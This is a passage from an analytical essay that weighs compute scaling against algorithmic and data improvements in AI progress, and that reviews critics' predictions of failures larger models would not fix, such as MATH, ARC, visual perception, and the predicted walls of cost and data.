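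Lohn and Musser compared an earlier version of this result, a 25-fold gain in efficiency by 2018, with a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the largest models. On a log scale, better methods account for about 20% of the combined growth. The comparison is imperfect because the efficiency figure is for image classifiers, while the compute figure includes programs that play Go.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a scaling law for image recognition in which the same compute achieves more each year, then used Shapley values to divide the credit for progress among algorithms, compute and data. A factor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the factors could have been introduced. Better algorithms received 25% to 70% of the credit, compute 30% to 55% and data 10% to 30%. These ranges are too wide to show which mattered most.

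Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to text. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a version of the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues in which both model size and data become more effective every year:

loss = E + A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

Here t is the number of years since a chosen starting date, and g and h are the yearly gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

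At this rate, efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while compute grew about a million-fold. Compute would then account for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in the models' predictions, and attributed 60% to 95% of it to scaling and the rest to algorithms. Scaling's share rose over time. Larger models and datasets account for about 59% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but 93% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

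These results assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. But the developers with the most compute often have the best methods too, and compute and methods grew together, so it is hard to separate their effects statistically. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate of efficiency growth could be as much as nine times lower. Ho, in the Epoch AI essay, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to the paper. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a yearly rate, and no model in the data showed a gain near that size.

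### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the changes that could have produced such a large gain. They trained small language models and removed newer components one at a time, such as a better optimizer or a different way of marking word order. Most of the components improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the components together gave only a 7.9-fold one. These figures include the switch from the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard for language before 2017, to the transformer. Even after adding other papers' estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

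They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023 gave most of the missing gain:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share on a log scale |
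|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute between size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

An advantage grows in this way when the two architectures' scaling laws have different exponents. Suppose the LSTM's reducible loss falls as C^(−0.06) and the transformer's as C^(−0.09), where C is compute measured in multiples of some small amount at which the two perform equally well. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs C^(0.09/0.06), or C^1.5, so the transformer's efficiency gain is C^0.5. With 10,000 times the compute, the same transformer architecture has a 100-fold gain.

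The same example shows why "scale or ideas" has no single answer. Effective compute, measured by what an LSTM would need, is:

| Design | Compute of 1 | Compute of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 10,000 |
| Transformer | 1 | 1,000,000 |

If the transformer is counted first, it adds nothing, because it is useless without the extra compute, and the whole million-fold gain is attributed to compute. If the extra compute is counted first, it multiplies effective compute by 10,000, and the transformer then multiplies it by 100. The transformer's share is then a third of the growth on a log scale, although 99% of the final effective compute would be missing without it. The Shapley method averages the two orders and gives the transformer a sixth. All three answers describe the same events correctly.

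The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth against that baseline is zero. Extending the 63% rate into the future would therefore predict gains that nobody already using transformers would see.

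The evidence for such strong dependence on scale is still thin. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure of 352 comes from extending a curve by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at only about 7-fold, with an interval of 3 to 46. Their estimate is probably lower because their formula counts some of the transformer's contribution as part of a steady yearly trend. Still, two careful studies differ by a factor of about 50 in their estimates of the gain from the most important method of the period.

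Finding new methods also takes compute. Ho's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers therefore need large experiments to find out which ones to keep. Small experiments can also hide the value of a good method. A researcher with a small budget might have tested the transformer, seen a modest gain and dropped it.

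### Better data

Most of these estimates count better training text as an improvement in methods, because it lowers the compute needed for a given result. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better recipes for building a model. They trained small models using combinations of seven published recipes and seven public collections of text, dating from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain.

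The oldest collection, OpenWebText, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest came from a much larger scrape of the web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. The resulting gain doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate. Data counts as part of scale, but this gain came from choosing text well at a fixed amount of compute, using a method that researchers had to devise.

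Going from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 improved efficiency about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains would give. The shortfall may partly be noise, but Gundlach and colleagues found a similar one when they combined components. Adding up the separate benefits of many improvements is likely to overstate their total.

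The result may not hold for the largest models. A small network has little capacity to spare for bad text, whereas a large one may do better with more text, even if the average quality is lower. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. Much of it prevented training from breaking down as models grew, or let developers use far more chips at once. This work makes billion-dollar training runs possible but has little effect on the results of tests on small models.

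Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so its efficiency figures can mislead if they leave out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, but it required a trained BERT. Training both from scratch would take 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up with less compute, but counting it as general progress in methods exaggerates how fast the leading models can improve.

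### Post-training

Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, has become a large part of developers' work. Few developers publish how much compute it takes, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast it is improving. Ho's essay collects the available evidence. Early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute, and earlier techniques usually each gave the same gain as 5 to 30 times more training compute. Anthropic has informally put the improvement at 3 times a year, without explaining the figure.

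*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. It attributes all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months to post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning, and none to larger pre-training runs. This use of reinforcement learning was a new method, but developers then improved it by scaling it up. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at that rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing capacity.

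Progress sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute did not start growing twice as fast at the same time, so the speedup is good evidence that a new method let developers get more from their compute.

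### The range of estimates

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ so much that the split between compute and better methods depends on which one is used. The table combines each estimate with fivefold yearly growth in compute.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text, small models | 1.6 | 78% |
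| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 1.7 | 75% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extended to 2023 compute | 2.1 | 68% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | 64% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models | 2.8 | 61% |
| Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay | All training, including post-training | 10 | 41% |

Ho's 80% interval for the last figure runs from 2 to 50 times a year, which would put compute's share between 70% and 29%. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain such a fast rate. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. A direct comparison of two other models gives a slower gain of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did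 much better on the MMLU exam questions.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale of capability and found yearly gains of 4 to 8 times. The calculation requires an assumption about how much compute alone improves a model, which is based on a single family such as Meta's Llama models. If compute appears to help less, more of the observed progress is attributed to better methods. The calculation also treats a method as equally helpful at every scale, which the results of Gundlach and colleagues contradict.

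Several widely quoted estimates, including one by Dario Amodei, put the gain from better methods at a factor of 3 or 4 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that this agreement is a coincidence. Two of the three figures it discusses are about the cost of training a model and the third is about the cost of running one, so they don't confirm each other.

### What the laboratories say about 2026

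The companies that train the largest models know more about their own methods than outside researchers do, but publish little about them. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and to organizational investment. AI was writing most of the company's production code by then, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate.

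The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are compatible if AI's help replaced other sources of progress, or kept up a pace that would otherwise have slowed. But neither statement included measurements that would let an outsider work out how much each source contributed, and a company can have commercial reasons to stress either its computing capacity or its use of AI in research.

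If AI systems do take over much of the research, it will become even harder to separate the contribution of compute from that of ideas, because running those systems takes compute. They may be especially useful for improving training data, because they can filter the text in one way, train a small model on it and check the result. They would be less useful for finding methods that help only in very large models, since each test would need an expensive training run.

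### How the surveyed judgments compare

In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, researchers estimated that the field would have made half as much progress over the past decade if hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, and also if algorithms had progressed half as much. The survey described the smaller fall in costs as "around half as far on a log scale". It would have meant a quarter as much hardware for the same money. At the rate Hernandez and Brown estimated, algorithms would have become more than 200 times as efficient in a decade, and with half that progress on a log scale, they would have ended up about 15 times less efficient. By this rough calculation, the respondents gave cheap hardware too much weight compared with algorithms.

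The researchers' answer was more accurate if it is read as being about compute in general, including how much developers spent on it. Erdil and Besiroglu's results for image recognition, the field's most prominent task at the time, are consistent with equal weights for compute and algorithms. But in language models up to 2023, scaling contributed more than algorithms in every estimate by Ho and colleagues, so a forecaster who had applied equal weights to the following years would have expected too little from compute.

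The 2022 expectation that better algorithms would overtake compute covers the period to 2032. Measured by effective compute, better methods contribute more than added compute only if they improve efficiency by more than 5 times a year. Ho's best guess is higher than that, but most of the published measurements are lower. Gelles and colleagues listed "more or better data" as a separate factor, so if Patel and Han are right about data, part of the efficiency gain should not count as better algorithms.

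The respondents' lower confidence in compute has held up less well so far. Training compute fell below its earlier trend, as Lohn and Musser had forecast, but Grok 4 still took about 1,600 times as much to train as GPT-3. Researchers were right to expect a lot from new methods, and reasoning models are the best example. But Ho thinks training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

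## Failures that researchers said larger models would not fix

Figures for effective compute describe average progress, so they don't show whether scale is sufficient to solve a particular problem. Critics of scale have named many tasks that they expected larger models to keep failing, and later models have been tested on most of them. A success is evidence that scale was sufficient only if the later model differed from the earlier ones mainly in size.

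### Questions about a world known only from text

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the islander's plea and some simple sums, and it failed at both.

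GPT-3, which came out the same year, gave usable advice about the bear and got 80% of three-digit additions right. It had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and far more training text, but nearly the same design. This is one of the clearest cases of scale fixing a specific failure that researchers had pointed out.

The argument does not depend on those examples. Bowman points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if meaning is defined as a relation between language and something outside it, a system that has only text cannot learn meaning. This implies nothing about how well the system will do on tasks that take place entirely in language. A model could use a detailed internal picture of the world to translate well and still count as working without meaning. Other researchers nevertheless cited the argument as if it were evidence of how language models perform.

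Gary Marcus published a set of everyday-reasoning prompts for GPT-2 in January 2020. In one, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 put the new total at 17. The larger GPT-3 answered most of these prompts correctly. In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published failures of GPT-3. In one, someone absent-mindedly adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying the drinker died. By mid-2022 a version of GPT-3 got most of these right, but the main known change was that OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions, not that it was larger.

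Bowman follows up an example that Marcus used in 2018, the reading test with distracting sentences. The best system in the original 2017 study scored 81 on the normal test and 39 on the harder version of the altered test. BERT, from 2018, scored 87 and 64, and XLNet, from 2019, scored 89 and 69. Both newer systems learned from large amounts of ordinary text before they saw the test's training questions, a new method at the time. Papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers from 2021 that analyzed language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, so a forecaster who relied on such papers would have been judging models two or three years old.

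Marcus also made a broader complaint in December 2022, when he told the New York Times that ChatGPT was unreliable, hallucinated and did not understand the physical world. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to*, he says that thousands of people have since told him scaling would solve these problems, but that it has not: "Not even close." Correct answers to a few published prompts can't refute the charge of unreliability, because developers may have trained on those prompts. Testing it requires measuring error rates on new questions.

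In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun gave the example of an object on a table that someone pushes. The object moves with the table, but LeCun said that no text explains this, so even a vastly more powerful model trained only on text would never learn it. ChatGPT, released that November, could answer such questions. Its developers had also trained it on human ratings of its answers, but those ratings probably didn't teach it how objects move. It apparently learned this from text, perhaps from many separate descriptions of moved furniture and spilled drinks.

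LeCun kept the same reason but changed his examples. A CNBC report from a Paris conference in 2023, relayed by Citi Newsroom, quotes him as saying that such systems do not understand the real world "because they are purely trained on text". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he pointed to physical skills, such as learning to drive in 20 hours, or clearing the dinner table and filling the dishwasher, which any ten-year-old can do. These are better tests of his view, because a system can't pass them by writing an answer. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, but they took far more than 20 hours to learn.

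### Pictures that follow several instructions

Image generators in 2022 could usually draw each thing in a prompt but mixed up how the things were related. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that a model would overcome this within three years. The bet used five prompts, one of which described a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. For Alexander to win, a model had to get every detail right in at least one of ten attempts on three of the five prompts.

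Alexander declared victory that September with pictures from Google's Imagen, but withdrew the claim after readers objected to the judging. The image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025 met the terms of the bet about two months before the deadline.

Alexander had said the bet was about size. The image generators of 2022 mostly started from random noise and removed it step by step, guided by a summary of the prompt. GPT-4o produced the picture within the same network that handled the text, so it could use what that network had learned about language. Alexander was right about the date, but because the design had changed, the result can't show that a larger version of the 2022 design would have been enough.

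### The MATH benchmark

The best-documented case began in March 2021 with *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues), which presented 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with a worked solution and a single final answer that a program can check. For comparison, the researchers gave six university students 20 of the problems each. One who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist got 90%.

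Language models got between 3.0% and 6.9%. Larger models did only slightly better:

| GPT-2 model (parameters) | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, assuming that accuracy kept rising by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in size. In the table, a 15-fold increase in size added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, from 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters to about 10³⁵. The researchers wrote that "scaling is not currently solving MATH" and that strong results would probably need new algorithms.

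That calculation extrapolates over 26 orders of magnitude from data that span little more than one. Its result also depends heavily on which models are used. When shown eight examples before answering, GPT-3 scored 3.0% with 13 billion parameters and 5.2% with 175 billion. On a logarithmic scale of parameters, a straight line through those two points reaches 40% at about 10²⁹ parameters, a million times fewer than the original calculation gave but still far more than any developer could build.

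#### What Minerva changed

Fifteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Minerva, which passed 40%. Google built Minerva in three sizes from its general language model PaLM.

First, they continued PaLM's training on a collection that included 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The usual cleaning of web text strips out formulas, so they wrote a procedure that kept them. Second, they showed the model four worked examples and had it write out its solution before giving an answer. Third, they sampled many solutions to each problem, 64 for the largest model and 256 for the others, and took the most common final answer. Voting helps because a problem usually has only one right answer, while wrong solutions can be spread across many different answers. If a model is right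 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the vote will almost always pick the right one.

The results make it possible to separate most of these changes from size:

| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical training (Minerva) | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

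The smallest Minerva, without voting, beat a PaLM more than 60 times its size. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters still added 7 points to PaLM's score, and 25 points to Minerva's with voting. As with the transformer and compute, each factor helped more when combined with the others, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

The larger models were also better at reasoning and calculation, not just recall. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at 216 problems on which the 8-billion-parameter and 62-billion-parameter models both gave confident answers and only one model was right. The larger model was right on 201 of them. On those 201, the smaller model's most common mistakes were faulty reasoning (82) and faulty calculation (70).

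Memorized answers could have inflated the scores, so the researchers took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with high confidence and searched for them in the mathematical web pages. None appeared in the closest matches. They also changed the wording or numbers of 20 solved problems, and accuracy did not clearly fall. They then read through correct answers by the same model and found that about 8% rested on bad reasoning. Removing the same share from the largest model's score of 50.3% would still leave about 46%.

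#### Who was right

The 62-billion-parameter model reached 40% with about 10²⁴ times fewer parameters than the trend implied, so the extrapolation was no guide to when models would get there. Hendrycks and colleagues had said "if trends continue", and they did not. But a reader in 2021 would reasonably have concluded that 40% was a long way off. Participants in a forecasting contest that year also expected much slower progress than occurred.

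The claim that size alone would not be enough to reach 40% has held up better. PaLM had three times as many parameters as the largest GPT-3 but scored only 8.8%. Nobody has reached 40% just by enlarging GPT-2 or GPT-3.

That doesn't prove it would have been impossible. A straight line through PaLM's smallest and largest models reaches 40% at about 10¹⁹ parameters. But PaLM's accuracy doubled when its size grew about ninefold, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. If it had kept doubling at that rate, about 60 trillion parameters would have been enough. Training such a model on the same 780 billion tokens as PaLM would take roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, less than Grok 4 took. Three data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and developers had no reason to run such an expensive test when training on better data took so little compute. The largest Minerva's extra mathematical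 training used only about 3% as many tokens as PaLM's original training.

The prediction that progress would need "new algorithmic advancements" is the hardest to judge. Minerva used the same network and training objective as PaLM. Its researchers called the new dataset their main novelty, and voting is a simple procedure that uses more test-time compute, which is a form of scale. Hendrycks and colleagues already had evidence that data mattered this much, because a 0.1-billion-parameter model that they first trained on their own collection of exercises did as well as a model 130 times larger without that training.

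They had also tried step-by-step answers, which lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake caused errors in the rest of the solution, and wrote that the method might help once models made fewer mistakes. This was a good prediction. The method worked only with larger models, so it looked useless when they tested it on small ones in 2021.

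By late 2024, reasoning models were solving more than 90% of MATH problems. They relied on reinforcement learning, which fits the 2021 call for new algorithms much better than Minerva does. Hendrycks and colleagues were probably right that increasing model size alone was impractical, but they were badly wrong about how far away the goal was, because the other changes took little time and few resources to find.

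### ARC and the problem of a moving test

Increasing model size alone worked worst on ARC, a test François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet made the puzzles different from one another so that practice on some would help little with the rest.

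GPT-3 solved none of the ARC puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much test-time compute. OpenAI had included many of the public training puzzles in its training data, which Chollet's rules allow but which makes o3's score harder to compare with those of earlier models. That alone doesn't explain so large an increase. Chollet correctly predicted that larger models of the same kind would not solve ARC, and he accepted the o3 result as a real advance in adapting to unfamiliar tasks.

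He has since replaced the test twice. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but made the puzzles harder to solve by trying many candidate rules. Reasoning models at first scored below 10%, but the best systems passed 50% by the end of that year. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, where the player has to discover the goal by acting. Leading models scored below 1% at its launch, but launch scores on this series have gone out of date within months.

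Chollet replaced the test because, he argued, once a machine has general intelligence, nobody should be able to write puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. That is a fair standard for AGI, but it also means that some version of ARC will always look unsolved shortly after its release. A low score on the newest version is therefore little evidence that the weakness will last.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

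The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, received 99 entries. The organizers awarded 11 third prizes and no higher ones.

One winning task asked models to finish a famous saying with an unexpected word. Larger models have learned the saying better, so they complete it in the usual way. Another task redefined a symbol and asked about it, for example setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. A third, called hindsight neglect, described a bet with very bad odds that happened to pay off and asked whether taking it had been wise. Each task resembles an easier one, and a model can get better at the easier task before it learns to distinguish the two.

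If that explanation is right, some of the declines should reverse in larger models, as six of the eleven did in Google's test. GPT-4 answered all the hindsight questions correctly in 2023, but that is weaker evidence that scale helped, because OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model. Google's researchers found that including one worked example in the prompt, or having the model reason step by step, reduced the problem on the four tasks where performance kept falling.

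The downward trends did not continue on most of the tasks as models grew, but greater size did not fix four of them, at least at the sizes tested. Such failures were also hard to find. The contest offered cash prizes for them, and only about one entry in nine won.

### What people see at a glance

The best evidence of a lasting weakness in late 2026 is that models still misread pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with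 text.

Part of the drop in consistency is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on independent questions gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The scores also depend on how the questions were chosen. Each family of questions began with one that at least one of five models had failed in spring 2026, and reviewers kept only those on which a failure would look absurd. Bowman had warned four years earlier that as long as a model makes any mistakes, someone can build a test from them on which it scores zero. The exam shows that these failures exist and are mostly visual, but not how common they are in ordinary use. It still gives some support to Marcus's complaint about reliability.

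Guo, Gu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) by choosing questions that were clear to people. They kept 522 out of 3,466, and three reviewers had to approve each one. The questions are about things that a picture or video implies without showing, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. The people's score is probably somewhat high because the reviewers dropped any question on which they disagreed, but that can't account for a gap of about 40 points.

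The models usually went wrong before they began to reason. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures and attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, 41% to missing something implied, and only 5% to faulty logic. Giving the models more reasoning effort and tools for manipulating the image brought modest gains. This makes sense if a model has misread the picture, because it will then reach a wrong answer even if it reasons carefully.

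*TuringSpace* (2026) found the same pattern in models that had to solve visual puzzles by clicking and dragging on a screen. Misreading the image, most often by misjudging depth, caused 57.1% of failures, while clumsy use of the screen caused only 7.4%. Seeing the results of their own actions did not help the models correct these errors. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three-dimensional reasoning from images, and people averaged 70.0% while the strongest model averaged 51.5%. On one of the thirteen tasks, people scored 93.3% and no model scored more than 7.2%.

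None of these comparisons isolates size. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, came closest, by testing 26 open models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters at several image resolutions. They fitted a formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues:

error = e∞ + A / N^α + B / R^β

N is the size of the language part of the model, R is the number of tokens that represent the image, and e∞ is the error that would remain however large both became. For most groups of questions, the fitted e∞ was close to zero, which seems to favor scale. But when the researchers tracked individual questions, they found that models got about 31% of them wrong nearly every time. On those questions, the probability of the correct answer rose by only 0.014 between the settings that used the least and the most compute, compared with 0.239 on the questions where scale helped. The highest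 fitted e∞ was 78%, for reasoning about whole scenes in aerial and satellite pictures.

The largest of these models is small by the standards of 2026, and an ability missing at this size may appear in a larger model, as addition did in GPT-3. Larger commercial models have also improved quickly. On Guo and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from scale. Extra test-time compute hasn't removed the weakness, but given this record it would be rash to predict that the weakness will persist through several more generations of models.

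This evidence also fits the critics' arguments only in part. Bender and Koller wrote about systems that have only text, while these models also train on pictures. LeCun's claim that the methods behind language models don't carry over well to video is better supported, since 23 of the 25 models that Guo and colleagues tested did worse on video than on still images.

### Whether models needed linguistic structure

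Michael and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers in 2022. About half expected some important problems to require explicit linguistic structure, which the survey defined as discrete, general-purpose representations grounded in linguistic theory, such as word senses, syntax and graphs of a sentence's meaning. About half expected some important problems to require inductive biases designed by experts, such as a universal grammar or symbolic systems.

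There was already evidence against the first view. Winograd schemas test the same skill as the WinoGrande questions that Branwen chose. On one set of them, according to Bowman, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of the same general kind, reached 96%. DeBERTa learned from text and had no built-in grammar or dictionary of senses, although one might expect a system to need some explicit representation of meaning to solve these schemas.

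Since then, language models have become good at translation, summarizing, conversation and answering questions. Researchers had long built explicit structure for these problems, but developers made this progress without adding parse trees. The prediction can't be strictly refuted, because it has no date and a single important problem would be enough to make it true. But nobody has yet identified such a problem, and a 50% chance now looks much too high.

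The prediction about expert-designed biases did somewhat better than the one about linguistic structure, if proof checkers count. Kelly and colleagues list recent AI work on the Navier–Stokes equations and the generalized Riemann hypothesis in which a proof checker verified the results. A proof checker is a symbolic system that experts designed, and it guarantees that each step is valid, which more text can't do. But it is separate from the network, and the survey asked about biases built into the system itself. If only built-in biases count, the prediction has fared about as badly as the one about linguistic structure. The separate prediction that linguistics or cognitive science would clearly inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 remains open.

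The large majority in the same survey who rejected the claim that scaling up established techniques would be enough have a better record, because reasoning models depend on a way of using reinforcement learning that was not yet established for language models in mid-2022. Like Hendrycks and colleagues in their work on MATH, the respondents were better at judging that something was missing than at saying what it was.

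### The cases side by side

Each failure below is classified by what had changed by the time of the first clear success. "Size" includes more training data of the same general kind.

| Case | Later result | What changed besides size |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed by size** | | |
| Bender and Koller's bear and sums (2020) | GPT-3, 2020 | Very little |
| Marcus's prompts for GPT-2 (2020) | GPT-3 got most right, 2020 | Very little |
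| Six of the eleven inverse scaling tasks (2022) | Reversed in a larger Google model, 2022 | Little |
| **Fixed by size plus new methods** | | |
| Marcus and Davis's prompts for GPT-3 (2020) | Later GPT-3 got most right, 2022 | Training to follow instructions, probably more important than size |
| LeCun's object on a table (2022) | ChatGPT, 2022 | Training on human ratings, though the knowledge probably came from text |
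| Alexander's five pictures (2022) | GPT-4o, 2025 | A different kind of image generator |
| 40% on MATH (2021) | Minerva, 2022 | Mathematical data, step-by-step answers, voting |
| ARC, first version (2019) | o3, 2024 | Reinforcement learning, test-time compute |
| **Not fixed** | | |
| Four of the inverse scaling tasks (2022) | Still worse at the largest size tested in 2022 | Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped |
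| Judging what a picture or video implies | Best model 53.6%, people 93.1%, October 2026 | More reasoning and image tools helped modestly |
| Answering easy visual questions every time | Most remaining errors of leading models, November 2026 | Extra reasoning helped little |

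## Predictions that scaling was about to stop paying off

Besides naming tasks that larger models would keep failing, some people have predicted that scaling as a whole was close to its limit. Some thought developers might run out of money or chips to build the next model, some thought they might run out of new text to train it on, and others thought the next model might be hardly better than the last. Headline writers tend to call any of these limits "a wall", but a shortage of money or text could end scaling even if larger models would still be better.

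### Money and chips

In December 2019 Jerome Pesenti, then the head of AI at Facebook, told Wired that the field's rate of progress could not last. He said the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold a year and might already be in seven figures. He predicted that it would not reach nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that", so "we're going to hit the wall" (Knight, 2019).

Knight (2023) reported in *OpenAI's CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over* that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost over $100 million. Little more than three years before the release, Pesenti had said that no company could pay a nine-figure sum. He was right that costs couldn't keep rising tenfold a year. At that rate, an experiment that cost between $1 million and $10 million in 2019 would have cost between $1 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2022. But even though he ran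 a large research group, he misjudged how much a company would pay for a model, which depends on how much it expects to earn from it.

Pesenti also thought that some areas had already reached the limit of scaling, but GPT-3 showed six months later that language had not. He was less pessimistic than the headlines, and Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019) quotes him saying in the same interview that the field was "still progressing fast". He wanted researchers to get more out of the compute they had, and later gains in efficiency suggest this was good advice.

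Lohn and Musser, who were policy analysts, considered the same kind of limit in a 2022 forecast for CSET. They predicted that growth in training compute would slow by a stated date, whereas Pesenti had predicted a wall, and they were right. But their forecast was easier to get right than it looked, because Epoch AI's larger dataset suggests that growth was already below the trend they used before they wrote.

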